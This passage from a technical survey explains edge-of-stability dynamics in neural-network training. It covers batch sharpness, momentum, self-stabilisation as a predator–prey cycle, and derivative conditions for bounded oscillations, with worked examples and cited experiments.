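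Variational learning uses random displacements instead. It trains a probability distribution over the weights, often a Gaussian around a mean. In the simplest form, each step draws N sets of weights from this distribution, averages their gradients and moves the mean accordingly. With a variance of s² in every direction and unlimited samples, the average gradient is about ∇L + ½s²∇tr H. This is the averaging identity, with displacements that come from sampling rather than oscillation.

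With few samples, the average gradient is also noisy. Ghosh, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Learning Finds Flatter Solutions at the Edge of Stability*, calculated when a step lowers the expected loss on a quadratic. In a direction of curvature λ where the gradient at the mean is g, their condition amounts to

λ(1 + λ²/z) < 2/η, with z = Ng²/s²

As z grows, the limit returns to 2/η. Sampling more widely or taking fewer samples lowers it. With η = 0.1 and z = 100, for example, the limit is 10 instead of 20. The sharpness of a fully connected network trained this way on CIFAR-10 hovered around the predicted value. A ResNet-20 and a vision transformer (an image network built on the architecture of language models) also had lower sharpness at the end of training than under plain gradient descent.

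The theorem alone doesn't explain why the sharpness should stop at this value. The condition marks where the expected loss stops falling, but on a quadratic the weights stay bounded up to λ = 2/η, because sampling them adds noise whose size doesn't depend on where the mean is. Ghosh and colleagues hypothesized that the result extends to neural networks and tested this by experiment. The averaging identity may explain what stops the sharpness from rising, since both the sampling and the extra oscillation push towards lower curvature.

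### The curvature that a batch sees

Ordinary minibatch training also shakes the weights, though nobody adds noise on purpose. The full-batch sharpness under SGD settles below 2/η, if it settles at all. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found another quantity that does settle at 2/η. They call it batch sharpness:

(average of g_Bᵀ H_B g_B) / (average of ‖g_B‖²)

Both averages are over random batches, and H_B is the Hessian of the loss on batch B alone. Batch sharpness measures the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient step, giving more weight to batches with larger gradients.

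Batch sharpness can be far from the full-batch curvature, as in the two-example loss from the previous section. One example has curvature 0.2 and the other 3.8, so the full-batch curvature is 2. At a displacement x, the two gradients are 0.2x and 3.8x, and the batch sharpness for batches of one is (0.2³ + 3.8³)/(0.2² + 3.8²) = 3.79. Setting this equal to 2/η gives a largest stable learning rate of 0.53. The exact condition for SGD gives 0.55, whereas full-batch gradient descent is stable up to 1.

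Andreyev and Beneventano trained a fully connected network, a small convolutional network and a ResNet-14 on 8,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. Batch sharpness rose and then levelled off around 2/η for a range of batch sizes and learning rates. The full-batch sharpness stopped rising at the same time, but at a lower value. This value was lower for smaller batches and approached the full-batch result for large enough batches. By their account, SGD finds flatter regions because the curvature of individual batches reaches the limit before the curvature of their average does.

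SGD oscillates even on a gentle quadratic because its gradients are noisy, so oscillation alone doesn't show that curvature is limiting the training. To tell the two causes apart, Andreyev and Beneventano changed the settings in the middle of a run. If noise alone drives the oscillation, a larger learning rate or a smaller batch only widens it somewhat. If curvature drives it, the loss spikes and the weights jump to a flatter region. Spikes appeared only when the change came after batch sharpness had reached 2/η. Changing the batch size is the stronger test because it leaves the full-batch loss and its sharpness unchanged. The full-batch sharpness was below 2/η both before and after the change, so it can't explain the spike.

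They also proved that on a quadratic, the mean squared batch gradient grows exponentially once batch sharpness exceeds 2/η by a small margin. This explains why SGD can't remain far above the limit. It doesn't determine where the full-batch sharpness will settle, which depends on the path training takes. When they cut the learning rate mid-run, the full-batch sharpness rose again but stopped short of the value it reached when the whole run used the smaller rate.

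### Momentum can tighten the limit

Most people who train with SGD add momentum, which keeps a running sum of past gradients:

v → βv + g_B, then w → w − ηv

With full batches, momentum with coefficient β raises the stability limit from 2/η to 2(1 + β)/η. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, found that momentum lowers the limit when batches are small. Batch sharpness levelled off near 2(1 − β)/η for small batches, near 2(1 + β)/η for large ones, and between the two for intermediate batch sizes. For η = 0.004 and a typical β of 0.9, the two levels are 50 and 950, compared with 500 without momentum.

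Momentum damps a regular bounce, because successive gradients point in opposite directions and partly cancel in the running sum. Random errors don't cancel in this way. The running sum carries each one forward for many steps, with a total weight of 1/(1 − β), as if the learning rate were η/(1 − β). In one dimension, if the curvature varies from batch to batch with mean a and variance s², Andreyev and colleagues give the largest stable learning rate as

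1/η_max = a/(2(1 + β)) + s²/(2a(1 − β))

The first term describes the regular bounce, and the second describes the randomness. In the two-example loss, a is 2 and s² is 3.24, and a momentum of 0.9 lowers the largest stable learning rate from 0.55 to 0.12. If both examples had curvature 2, making s² zero, the same momentum would raise the limit from 1 to 1.9.

The interventions are consistent with this. In a run with batches of 16, raising β from 0.9 to 0.95 set off a spike in the loss, after which batch sharpness settled at a lower level. With batches of 4, training with η = 0.001 and β = 0.9 reached about the same full-batch sharpness as training without momentum at η = 0.01. The two runs took different paths, so the larger effective learning rate explains the sharpness they reached but not the whole trajectory.

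No theorem yet ties instability under momentum directly to batch sharpness. The experiments cover only fairly small image networks, up to a ResNet-18, trained with squared error. The 2026 paper also defines batch sharpness differently from the 2024 paper, computing the ratio for each batch and then averaging the ratios. The two definitions are not interchangeable, because in the two-example loss the 2026 version gives 2, which is no higher than the full-batch curvature, instead of 3.79.

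### Towards an averaged equation for minibatch training

Batch sharpness locates the limit but doesn't describe the average path. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (Liao, Kolomvaki and Kyrillidis, 2026) comes closest to an averaged equation for minibatch training at the edge.

The two-weight valley shows their idea. Its curvature stops rising when the variance of the oscillation, σ², is 1. Without noise, gradient descent can sustain an oscillation of that size only if the curvature reaches the limit of 20. Suppose that each gradient has a random error across the valley with a variance of 10. Just below the limit, oscillations die out slowly, and the noise keeps renewing them. At a curvature of about 19.5, this holds σ² steady at 1, so the curvature stops rising there instead of at 20.

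For a general loss, Liao and colleagues find that the sharpness settles below 2/η by

ηβ_Sσ_u²/(4α)

Here σ_u² is the variance of the gradient noise in the steepest direction, and α is −∇L·∇S, the rate at which moving down the gradient would raise the sharpness. β_S is the squared length of ∇S after removing its component in the steepest direction, and is unrelated to momentum. In the valley, α is ½ and β_S is 1, so the formula gives a gap of 0.5, matching the direct calculation.

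They tested the formula on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, where the limit is 200. A fully connected network settled at a sharpness of 207.8 with full batches, 207.4 with batches of 1,000 and 190.8 with batches of 50. A convolutional network settled at about 202 with full batches and 131 with batches of 50. The noise variance should be inversely proportional to the batch size, and so should the gap between the full-batch and mini-batch sharpness. In the fully connected network, the gap shrank somewhat faster, in proportion to the batch size to the power −1.27.

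These tests support the direction of the effect better than its size. Liao and colleagues often measured a negative α, for which the formula makes no sense. They explain that α should be positive on the smooth reference path of their theory, but that they could measure it only at the oscillating weights. With cross-entropy loss, the convolutional network never reached the edge. Its sharpness peaked near 95 and fell to about 15, regardless of the batch size.

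Liao and colleagues' result also conflicts with earlier experiments by Andreyev and Beneventano, who found no power law relating the gap to the batch size. They also added Gaussian noise to the full-batch gradient, either equally in all directions or with the diagonal part of SGD's own noise covariance, and the sharpness still rose to about 2/η. Only random reweighting of the examples, which changes the Hessian from step to step as minibatches do, kept the sharpness well below that level. Liao and colleagues' formula leaves out this variation in the Hessian and depends only on the variance of the gradient noise along the steepest direction. They also measured batch sharpness, averaging ratios as the momentum paper did. With batches of 100, it was about 183 while the full-batch sharpness was about 200, but batch sharpness would have to be the higher of the two to explain the lower plateau.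 The gap may have two causes, extra oscillation from gradient noise and a stricter limit from uneven batches, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes.

Averaged equations for minibatch training therefore exist for special cases. SGD with label noise follows gradient descent on a penalised loss when the loss is near zero. The minibatch gradient-norm penalty applies more widely, provided that the steps are small. Liao and colleagues proved that a simplified random process tracks SGD at the edge of stability for a limited number of steps if the noise is small and one direction is clearly the steepest. To derive the gap, they also assumed that the slope and curvature terms stay constant while the oscillation settles. Their result gives the average sharpness at equilibrium, but not a smooth equation for the averaged weights over a whole training run.

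## The feedback loop that holds curvature at the limit, 2022

Full-batch gradient descent has no gradient noise, so something else must set the size of its bounces. In 2022, one group studied this by altering the algorithm so that its steps never shrink, which forces it to keep bouncing near a minimum. Another group kept ordinary gradient descent and showed that the bouncing and the sharpness regulate each other.

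### Steps that never shrink

Ordinary gradient descent slows down near a minimum because the gradient shrinks there. Arora, Li and Panigrahi (2022), in *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning*, studied two variants that don't slow down. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by its own length,

w → w − η∇L/‖∇L‖

so every step has length η. The other variant is gradient descent on √L, for a loss whose lowest value is zero. Across a valley with L = ½Sx², the square root is |x|√(S/2). This is a V with a sharp point at the bottom, and its walls are equally steep at every distance from the floor.

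Neither variant can come to rest on the floor. Under normalised gradient descent, x ends up hopping between two points on opposite sides that are η apart, such as 0.3η and −0.7η, so its average distance from the floor is η/2. Each hop also moves the weights a little along the valley. On a level floor the lengthwise slope is ½x²∇S, and the whole gradient has a length of about S|x|. One step therefore moves the weights lengthwise by −η|x|∇S/(2S), which averages to

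−(η²/4)∇S/S = −(η²/4)∇ln S

The same calculation for gradient descent on √L gives −(η²/8)∇S per step. Both variants drift towards lower sharpness without any randomness.

Arora and colleagues proved these two formulas for losses with many weights, in the limit of small η. Training has two phases. The first lasts on the order of 1/η steps, during which the weights follow the gradient flow until they are within a distance of order η from the set of minima. The second lasts on the order of 1/η² steps, during which the weights oscillate across that set while drifting along it. The second phase is much longer because, as with label noise, each step moves the weights along the set by a distance of only order η².

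With many weights, the loss can curve in many directions. Arora and colleagues proved that, on a quadratic, the displacement under normalised gradient descent lines up with the most curved direction, unless its component in that direction is exactly zero at some step. The drift therefore lowers the sharpness, whereas label noise lowers the trace.

The proof assumes that the minima form a smooth surface, that the Hessian has the same rank everywhere on it, and that the largest eigenvalue is unique. It also requires a sizeable displacement along the steepest direction at the start of the second phase, and an occasional random perturbation of size η¹⁰⁰. The perturbation moves the weights out of lopsided cycles, which are unstable but could continue forever if every step were computed exactly. Arora and colleagues saw the predicted behaviour in experiments without the perturbation, and suggest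 that rounding errors may have the same effect.

They trained a VGG-16 network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with both variants, using squared error and smooth activation functions. The sharpness fell over time, and by the end of training the gradient pointed almost exactly along the direction of highest curvature. In a stricter test, they first trained a network with one hidden layer on 1,000 handwritten digits until its loss was about 10⁻³. From there they ran normalised gradient descent and, separately, a smooth flow along the minima that lowers the sharpness. After they matched the time scales, the two runs had the same sharpness, Hessian trace and test accuracy throughout, and their weights stayed close together.

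These results prove that deterministic bouncing can lower the sharpness, but they don't explain why the sharpness hovers at 2/η in ordinary training. Normalised gradient descent has an effective learning rate of η/‖∇L‖, which grows without bound as the gradient shrinks, so it reaches the stability limit at any curvature. Ordinary gradient descent would settle at a minimum whose sharpness is below 2/η. The proof also applies only when the loss is near its minimum, and the edge of stability begins long before then.

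### The four stages

Damian and colleagues found a mechanism that works for ordinary gradient descent and doesn't need a minimum nearby. Take a point w* where the sharpness has just reached 2/η, and define two numbers there:

α = −∇L·∇S

β = ‖∇S‖²

As before, α is the rate at which moving down the gradient raises the sharpness, so progressive sharpening means that α is positive. β sets how strongly the implicit sharpness penalty lowers the sharpness.

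Two coordinates then describe the motion. The first, x = u·(w − w*), is the displacement from w* along the steepest direction u. The second, y = ∇S·(w − w*), is, to first order, the sharpness minus 2/η. In the two-weight valley of the first section, y stood for the curvature itself rather than its excess over the limit.

In the first stage, progressive sharpening, x is small, so the gradient is close to its value at w* and each step raises y by ηα.

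The second stage, which Damian and colleagues call blowup, begins when y becomes positive. Across the valley, gradient descent acts as it does on a parabola with curvature 2/η + y, so

x → x − η(2/η + y)x = −(1 + ηy)x

The displacement changes sign at every step, and its size grows by a factor of 1 + ηy.

In the third stage, self-stabilisation, the bounce is large enough for the implicit sharpness penalty to matter. The penalty changes the sharpness by −½ηβx² per step, and together with progressive sharpening this gives

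y → y + η(α − βx²/2)

Once |x| exceeds √(2α/β), the sharpness falls. It keeps falling until it is below 2/η.

The bounce is still large at that point, so the sharpness continues to drop. But y is negative, so the factor 1 + ηy is less than one and the bounce shrinks, which is the fourth stage, the return to stability. Once |x| falls back below √(2α/β), the sharpness rises again and the cycle repeats.

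The two update rules describe all four stages, and they balance at y = 0 and |x| = √(2α/β). In the two-weight valley, they balance at |x| = 1, where the table in the first section showed no lengthwise movement. The rules are exact for that valley. For a general loss, this first derivation assumes that ∇S is perpendicular to u and that the loss has no curvature along ∇L or ∇S, and it drops all higher-order terms.

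This balance explains why the sharpness settles at 2/η. Below 2/η, any bounce dies out, which removes the only force opposing progressive sharpening, so the sharpness rises. Above 2/η, the bounce grows until that force is strong enough to bring the sharpness back down. The speed of progressive sharpening affects how large the bounce must be, but not where the sharpness settles.

*Analyzing Sharpness along GD Trajectory* (2022), which appeared at about the same time, also divides the edge of stability into four phases. It replaces the sharpness with the size of the weights in the network's output layer, which rises and falls with the sharpness in experiments. This makes a proof possible for a two-layer linear network, but it limits the explanation to one kind of architecture, while Damian and colleagues need only the derivatives of the loss.

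### One turn of the cycle

Because x changes sign at every step, no smooth curve can follow it, but one can follow its size. Write X for |x| and Y for y, and let one step take a time η. For small η the update rules become

X′ = XY

Y′ = α − βX²/2

Damian and colleagues point out that this is a predator–prey system. To see the resemblance, let p = βX²/2 be the number of predators and q = e^Y the number of prey. Then

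q′ = q(α − p)

p′ = 2p ln q

Sharpness above the limit makes the oscillation grow, and the oscillation then reduces the sharpness, much as prey feed the predators that reduce their numbers. The prey multiply at the rate α when there are few predators, and predators multiply only when prey are plentiful. The textbook Lotka–Volterra equations have q − 1 in place of ln q, but the two are nearly equal near the balance point.

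As in other predator–prey systems, the populations go round in closed loops. Damian and colleagues found a quantity that stays constant along each loop:

z − ln z − 1 + Y²/α, where z = βX²/(2α)

The terms in z contribute 2Y(z − 1) to the quantity's time derivative, and the last term contributes 2Y(1 − z). These cancel, so the quantity stays constant. It is zero at the balance point and larger on larger loops.

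For example, let α = β = 1 and start with the sharpness exactly at the limit and a small bounce of X = 0.1. Then z = 0.005 and the conserved quantity is 4.30. The excess sharpness Y peaks when z = 1, where the terms in z vanish, so its peak is √4.30 = 2.07. The bounce peaks when Y = 0, where z − ln z − 1 = 4.30. The only solution besides the starting value is z = 7.29, which gives X = 3.8, compared with X = √2 at the balance point.

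| Time | Size of the bounce, X | Excess sharpness, Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2.3 | 1.41 | 2.07 |
| 3.0 | 3.8 | 0 |
| 3.7 | 1.41 | −2.07 |
| 6.0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With η = 0.01, one turn takes roughly 600 steps, and the sharpness moves only between about 198 and 202. The loss changes far more because the bounce adds about X²/η to it, which grows more than a thousandfold between the start and the peak. The bounce is larger than its balance value for less than a quarter of the turn, so the loss has short spikes separated by long quiet stretches. Cohen and colleagues saw the same pattern in their 2021 runs.

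A smaller initial bounce produces a larger loop, because the sharpness has more time to climb before the bounce is big enough to counteract it. The effect is weak, though: if X starts at 0.001 instead of 0.1, the peak excess sharpness rises from 2.07 to 3.7 and the peak bounce from 3.8 to 5.9. Both peaks grow only with the square root of the logarithm of √(2α/β)/X(0), so the sharpness and the bounce both stay bounded. Faster progressive sharpening enlarges the swings in both, while a larger β makes the bounces smaller.

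The loops close exactly only in continuous time. Under the discrete update rules, the quantity conserved in continuous time rises slightly at every step, so each loop in the two-weight valley is a little wider than the last. In real networks, the swings usually shrink instead, because of effects that these two rules leave out.

### The path that gradient descent tracks

Self-stabilisation explains the motion in two directions, u and ∇S. In all other directions, such as the third weight's direction in Damian and colleagues' toy valley, gradient descent keeps moving downhill.

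Removing the bounce leaves a smoother path, which Damian and colleagues describe as projected gradient descent. Each step of this method has two parts. The first is an ordinary gradient step, −η∇L. The second moves the weights to the nearest point of the stable region at which the gradient has no component along u. To leading order, the result is a gradient step without its components along u and ∇S, so the sharpness stays at 2/η. If it runs to convergence, the method solves a constrained problem:

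minimise L(w) subject to S(w) ≤ 2/η

Their main theorem compares gradient descent with this path. Let w† be the point that projected gradient descent has reached after the same number of steps. Then, up to small errors,

L(w) = L(w†) + x²/η

S(w) = 2/η + y + (∇S·u)x

The last term in the sharpness changes sign at every step, and it vanishes when ∇S is perpendicular to u. The distance between w and w† stays of order √(2α/β), the size of the balanced bounce. The loss on the projected path falls at every step, because that path is stable. Over short periods, changes in the x²/η term hide this decline, but x stays bounded, so the decline eventually outweighs them. The loss therefore goes up and down from step to step but falls in the long run.

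The theorem assumes that progressive sharpening continues all along the projected path, with ∇L and ∇S never close to perpendicular. It also assumes that only one eigenvalue is unstable, so the second-largest must stay a fixed proportion below 2/η. The fourth derivatives of the loss must be small compared with the square of the third derivatives, or the expansion behind the update rules fails. Away from u, both the curvature and the third derivatives must be much gentler than the worst case, and the Hessian must have no strongly negative eigenvalues.

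The guarantee also lasts only on the order of 1/ε steps, where ε = η√α. That is comparable to a single turn, which takes about 6/ε steps for a loop shaped like the one in the table. The guarantee requires that the bounce never become much smaller than its balance value, since a tiny bounce makes the timing of the next spike very sensitive to small errors. The theorem assumes progressive sharpening without explaining it, and it doesn't prove that gradient descent reaches a solution of the constrained problem, a question Damian and colleagues leave open.

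The source of the sharpening is known in one setting, where normalisation layers make a network's output independent of the overall scale of its weights. Doubling all the weights then divides the sharpness by four. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights added to the loss, shrinks the weights and so raises the sharpness until it reaches 2/η. Damian and colleagues show that in this case the constrained problem is equivalent to minimising the original loss plus a multiple of the sharpness, with both measured after rescaling the weights to length one. Lyu, Li and Arora had already proved that gradient descent reduces this rescaled sharpness, and the feedback loop explains how.

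### Tests on networks

Damian and colleagues tested the theory on three networks, all trained with full batches and squared error. Two were three-layer networks, one fully connected and one convolutional, trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. The third was a small Transformer trained to classify the sentiment of film-review sentences. In one run, the fully connected network had a learning rate of 0.02, which puts the limit at 100. Its sharpness reached 100 after about 2,200 steps and stayed close to that value for the rest of training.

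From the moment each run became unstable, they computed four paths side by side: gradient descent, gradient flow, projected gradient descent, and the path that their equations predict. For this they used a more general form of the rule for y,

y → η Σ β(s)(δ(s)² − x(s)²)/2

where the sum runs over all steps s since the instability began, and δ(s) is the balanced bounce √(2α/β) at step s. The weight β(s) measures how much of the push at step s still affects the sharpness now. In the simplified system every push lasts for ever, while in a real network the curvature along ∇S can gradually undo it.

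The predictions closely matched the loss, the sharpness and the distance from the projected path. Gradient descent stayed near the projected path throughout but moved away from the gradient flow at a steady rate. After a few cycles, the swings in the sharpness died down and the bounce settled at its predicted balance value. Making these predictions required measuring derivatives of the loss along the projected path, with three eigenvalue calculations for every projection. The experiments therefore test the mechanism but don't offer a way to forecast a training run with little computation. The researchers stopped each run when the second-largest eigenvalue reached 1.9/η, so the results don't cover the later phase in which several directions are unstable.

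The assumption about fourth derivatives failed for a ResNet-18 and in several runs with logistic loss, a standard loss for two-class problems. The walls of the valley were then noticeably different from a parabola. Damian and colleagues corrected for this with a function F(x), the difference between the actual loss across the valley and the parabola x²/η. The rule for x becomes

x → −(1 + ηy)x − ηF′(x)

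and the rule for y doesn't change. The bounce therefore still balances at δ = √(2α/β), whatever the shape of the walls. This differs from theories with only one weight, in which the shape of the walls alone determines the size of the bounce. The sharpness now settles at

2/η − F′(δ)/δ + F″(δ)

The sharpness is 8cδ² below the limit of 2/η if the walls flatten with height, as with F = −cx⁴, and the same amount above it if they steepen, as with F = +cx⁴. The loss usually had flattening walls when a run first became unstable and steepening walls later. This may explain the visible gap between the sharpness and 2/η that Cohen and colleagues found with cross-entropy. The corrected equations tracked gradient descent in every setting the team tried.

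The feedback loop may also explain why it often helps to raise the learning rate η gradually at the start of training (warm-up). If the sharpness starts far above 2/η, the weights may diverge before self-stabilisation can bring it down. A small increase in η puts the sharpness only slightly above the new limit, so the loop can lower it safely before the next increase.

### Convergence proofs for least squares and classification

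Damian and colleagues checked their assumptions numerically for each network and did not give a rate of convergence. Later proofs for much simpler models verify their assumptions analytically and give a rate.

*Convergence Rates for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (MacDonald, Min and colleagues, 2025) analyzes models with a single output and a single target value, trained with squared error. The weights that fit the target form a surface. Near this surface, gradient descent bounces across it while drifting along it. The drift is gradient descent on the sharpness, with a step size proportional to η times the square of the bounce's size. The loss is constant along the surface, so progressive sharpening plays no part.

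A simple example is a product of two weights, ab, with a target of 1. The sharpness at the minima, where ab = 1, is a² + b², and its lowest value is 2, at a = b = 1. The limit 2/η equals this lowest sharpness when the learning rate is 1. With a learning rate below 1, the bouncing stops after a finite time and the weights converge quickly to a minimum that is stable but not the flattest. At exactly 1, the weights keep bouncing while they approach the flattest minimum at a slow, power-law rate. Slightly above 1, no minimum is stable, and the weights settle into a permanent bounce between two points centred on the flattest one. The proofs apply to weights that start close enough to this minimum.

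Classification needs a different argument because its usual losses have no minimum. If a linear model can separate two classes perfectly, then scaling up its weights always lowers the logistic loss further, and the valley floor runs off to infinity. Tarmoun, MacDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Classification with Large-Step Gradient Descent*, illustrate this with the loss

L = e^(−s)x²

where s is the position along the valley and x the displacement across it. The curvature across the valley is λ = 2e^(−s), which falls as s grows. One step of gradient descent gives

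x → (1 − ηλ)x

s → s + ½ηλx²

If λ starts above 2/η, the bounce grows, but each bounce also moves the weights forward to a flatter part of the valley. With η = 10, the limit is 0.2. Starting at s = 2 and x = 0.1, where the curvature is 0.27, four steps widen the bounce to 0.59 and reduce the curvature to 0.18, which is below the limit, so the bounce then shrinks.

The growth of the bounce is limited because it has to be paid for in forward movement. In one step, x² grows by ηλ(ηλ − 2)x², which is 2(ηλ − 2) times the distance that s moves forward. Since λ only falls, adding up the steps gives

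x² ≤ x₀² + 2(ηλ₀ − 2)(s − s₀)

where the subscript 0 marks the starting values. The weights need to move only a fixed distance to reach the stable region, so the bounce can grow only by a fixed amount on the way. In the example, the bound on x² after four steps is 0.56, and the actual value is 0.35.

Tarmoun and colleagues proved an inequality of the same form for a class of losses whose valley floor is a straight line. They assume that the gradient at every point on the line runs along it, and that the curvature near the line is close to the curvature on it. The loss and the curvature must both fall as one moves forward along the line, and decay exponentially far along it. The learning rate must be large enough to start the bouncing but small enough to keep the bounce near the line. Such learning rates exist just above the stability limit whenever the initial bounce is small.

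They verified these assumptions for logistic loss on symmetric data, where every example has a mirror image in the other class, and for a version of cross-entropy with several classes. In these settings, the valley floor is the max-margin direction, which separates the classes by the widest gap. Gradient descent enters the stable region after a finite number of steps. After that, the loss and the sharpness both fall at least as fast as 1/t, where t is the number of steps.

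In these models, moving downhill lowers the curvature, so α is negative on the valley floor. The curvature starts above the limit, drops below it once and stays there, much as it does in the early loss spikes that Lewkowycz and colleagues studied. The proof therefore covers the half of the feedback loop in which bouncing lowers the curvature, but not the half in which progressive sharpening repeatedly brings it back to the limit in deep networks.

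It also shows that the bounce can leave a lasting sideways displacement. After training becomes stable, the curvature fades as the weights move forward, and so does the force that pulls them back to the floor. If the examples closest to the class boundary don't vary in every sideways direction, part of the displacement remains at any finite time. In one experiment, Tarmoun and colleagues used learning rates between one and three times the stability limit for the starting point. Larger rates left a larger sideways displacement and a wider angle to the max-margin direction, but this difference was not visible from the loss alone.

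## Oscillations that stay bounded without any drift

Self-stabilisation limits oscillations by moving the weights to a less curved part of the valley. A rival explanation is that the valley's walls flatten with height. The gradient far from the bottom is then smaller than it would be if the curvature were constant, which can be enough to stop the oscillations from growing even if the weights don't drift.

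### A valley with one weight

Take the loss f(x) = ½x² − ¼x⁴ and a learning rate of η = 2.1. The slope is x − x³, so one step of gradient descent is

x → −1.1x + 2.1x³

The curvature at the minimum, x = 0, is 1, which is above the stability limit of 2/η ≈ 0.952. On a parabola with this curvature, every bounce would be 10% larger than the last. On this loss, small bounces grow, but large ones shrink. From x = 0.5, the next positions are −0.288, 0.266 and −0.253. The weight ends up jumping between 0.218 and −0.218, where each step only flips the sign of x. This happens from any start between −1 and 1, except the few that land exactly on 0.

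A pair of points like this is a two-step orbit. The slope of the update rule at x = ±0.218 is −1.1 + 6.3x² = −0.8, so each step multiplies a small deviation from the orbit by −0.8, and the deviation shrinks toward zero. The weight has no second direction to drift along, so the centre of the oscillation stays at 0 and the curvature there stays at 1.

*On the Stability of Nonlinear Dynamics in GD and SGD* (Mulayoff and Stich, 2026) compares this loss with ½x² + ¼x⁴, whose walls steepen with height. Both losses have the same curvature at the minimum, but gradient descent on the second diverges as soon as η exceeds 2. On the first, whose walls flatten, the two-step orbit is stable up to η = 3. Larger learning rates produce more complicated cycles and then chaos, and gradient descent diverges only above η = 4. If the learning rate drops below 2 during a stable oscillation, the weight settles at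 the minimum it was oscillating around.

### The condition on the third and fourth derivatives

Most valleys are not symmetrical, so the third derivative matters too. Chen and Bruna (2022), in *Beyond the Edge of Stability via Two-step Gradient Updates*, asked when two steps of gradient descent bring a single weight back to where it started. They proved that such orbits exist for learning rates just above 2/f″ if, at the minimum,

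3(f‴)² − f″f⁗ > 0

Their theorem requires a nonzero f‴. A separate lemma covers symmetrical cases like the one above, where f‴ = 0 and f⁗ = −6.

One way to derive the condition is to follow the centre of the bounce, as Litman (2026), in *The Origin of Edge of Stability*, does for any number of weights. Let the two points of the orbit be m + a and m − a, measured from the minimum. The centre stays where it is only if the slopes at the two points cancel. Expanding the slope to third order gives

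m ≈ −f‴a²/(2f″)

Each step also has to cover the distance 2a, so the slopes must be ±2a/η. This requires

2/η ≈ f″ + f‴m + f⁗a²/6 = f″ − a²(3(f‴)² − f″f⁗)/(6f″)

When η is just above 2/f″, the left side is just below f″, so a real bounce size a exists only if the bracket is positive.

The fourth derivative describes how the valley's walls flatten or steepen. The third derivative makes the valley lopsided and shifts the centre of the bounce towards the less curved side. The force behind this shift is ½a²f‴, the implicit sharpness penalty with σ² = a². It acts along the direction of the bounce, and the pull of the minimum stops the shift after a short distance. So even with one weight, part of the condition comes from a small drift.

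Chen and Bruna's main example, ¼(x² − 1)², shows this. At the minimum x = 1, the derivatives are f″ = 2, f‴ = 6 and f⁗ = 6. The positive fourth derivative works against a stable oscillation, but the third derivative outweighs it, and the condition evaluates to 108 − 12 = 96. With step size η = 1.05, the weight alternates between 0.873 and 1.091. The midpoint is 0.982, where the curvature is 1.89 instead of 2.

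The same orbit appears in the previous section's product of two weights with a target of 1. When η is slightly above 1, the drift can't go past the flattest minimum, and the weights keep oscillating around it. Chen and Bruna point out that the projected path, which the theory of self-stabilisation uses as its reference, doesn't exist at such learning rates.

### Several weights

For losses with many weights, Chen and Bruna suggested that their condition must hold along the steepest direction, u. Mulayoff and Stich proved that this is sufficient but not necessary. Their exact condition, for a minimum with positive curvature in every direction and a unique largest eigenvalue, is equivalent to

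3 Σᵢ (∇S·vᵢ)²/λᵢ > ∇⁴L[u, u, u, u]

where λᵢ and vᵢ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of the Hessian. Chen and Bruna's version keeps only the term with vᵢ = u. The other terms describe how far the bounce can push its own centre sideways, towards lower sharpness. They are larger in flatter directions, where the minimum pulls back less.

Mulayoff and Stich illustrate this with the loss

L(x, y) = ½x² + y²/10 + kx²y + x⁴/10

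The walls in x steepen with height, so if y were fixed at 0, gradient descent would diverge just above η = 2. But a bounce between x = a and x = −a pushes y to −5ka², which lowers the curvature across the valley by 10k²a². The steepening walls raise it by 0.4a². The bounce therefore stays bounded only if k² exceeds 0.04, so k must be above 0.2 or below −0.2. In the paper's numerical runs, gradient descent switched from diverging to a stable orbit at exactly these values.

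All three valleys in the table have a stable bounce, but only the first has the same curvature at the centre of the bounce as at the minimum.

| Loss | η | Limit 2/η | Curvature at the minimum | Curvature at the centre of the bounce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½x² − ¼x⁴ | 2.1 | 0.952 | 1 | 1 |
| ¼(x² − 1)² | 1.05 | 1.905 | 2 | 1.89 |
| The two-weight loss with k = 0.5 | 2.1 | 0.952 | 1 | 0.943 |

The valley floor of an overparameterised network contains directions with λᵢ = 0, which the theorem excludes. As λᵢ approaches zero, its term in the sum grows without limit unless ∇S has no component in that direction. Nothing pulls the centre back, so the push keeps moving it until the curvature falls to the limit. Self-stabilisation relies on this drift. The two accounts therefore correspond to the two sides of one inequality, with drift on the left and the shape of the walls on the right.

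### Walls that flatten with height

In *Beyond the Quadratic Approximation*, Ma, Kunin and colleagues (2022) studied the walls in real networks by training a VGG11 and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, and a DenseNet121 on part of CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs with more classes. Once the loss had stopped or nearly stopped falling, they computed it along the line through the current weights in the gradient direction. In all three networks, the loss grew more slowly than a parabola, and its curvature was highest near the bottom.

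They also proved a result for a single weight that holds at any distance from the minimum. If the loss is symmetrical and its curvature falls steadily to zero on both sides, gradient descent ends in a two-step orbit from almost every start, however far η is above the limit. The weight then alternates between a and −a, where a solves f′(a)/a = 2/η.

Ma and colleagues suggest that uneven training data can produce walls of this kind. In their toy network with one adjustable weight w, an example with input x > 0 contributes x²w² to the loss until |w| reaches 1/x, and a constant 1 beyond that. Larger inputs therefore give narrower, steeper wells. Every example adds curvature near w = 0, but further out only the examples with small inputs do.

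In Damian and colleagues' runs, however, the walls usually steepened later in training, and steepening walls can't limit the oscillations.

### Bounded bounces on a sloping curvature

Ma and colleagues recognised that a fixed bounce around one minimum doesn't describe a network, whose loss keeps falling at the edge of stability. They therefore added a level floor to their one-weight valley and let the curvature change along it. If the bounce adjusts quickly to the local curvature, each step moves the weights along the floor by −a²∇ln S, where a is the size of the bounce and S is the sharpness. This is the usual drift, −½ηa²∇S, with S set to 2/η. The bounce therefore still lowers the curvature, even though the valley's walls limit its size.

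Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example*, worked this out for the loss ¼(1 − x²y²)². Let e = xy − 1 be the displacement from the floor, and let v measure how far the weights lie beyond the point on the floor where the sharpness is 2/η, with positive v on the sharper side. Over two steps, approximately,

e → e + 8√η·ve − 16e³

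v → v − 4η^(3/2)e²

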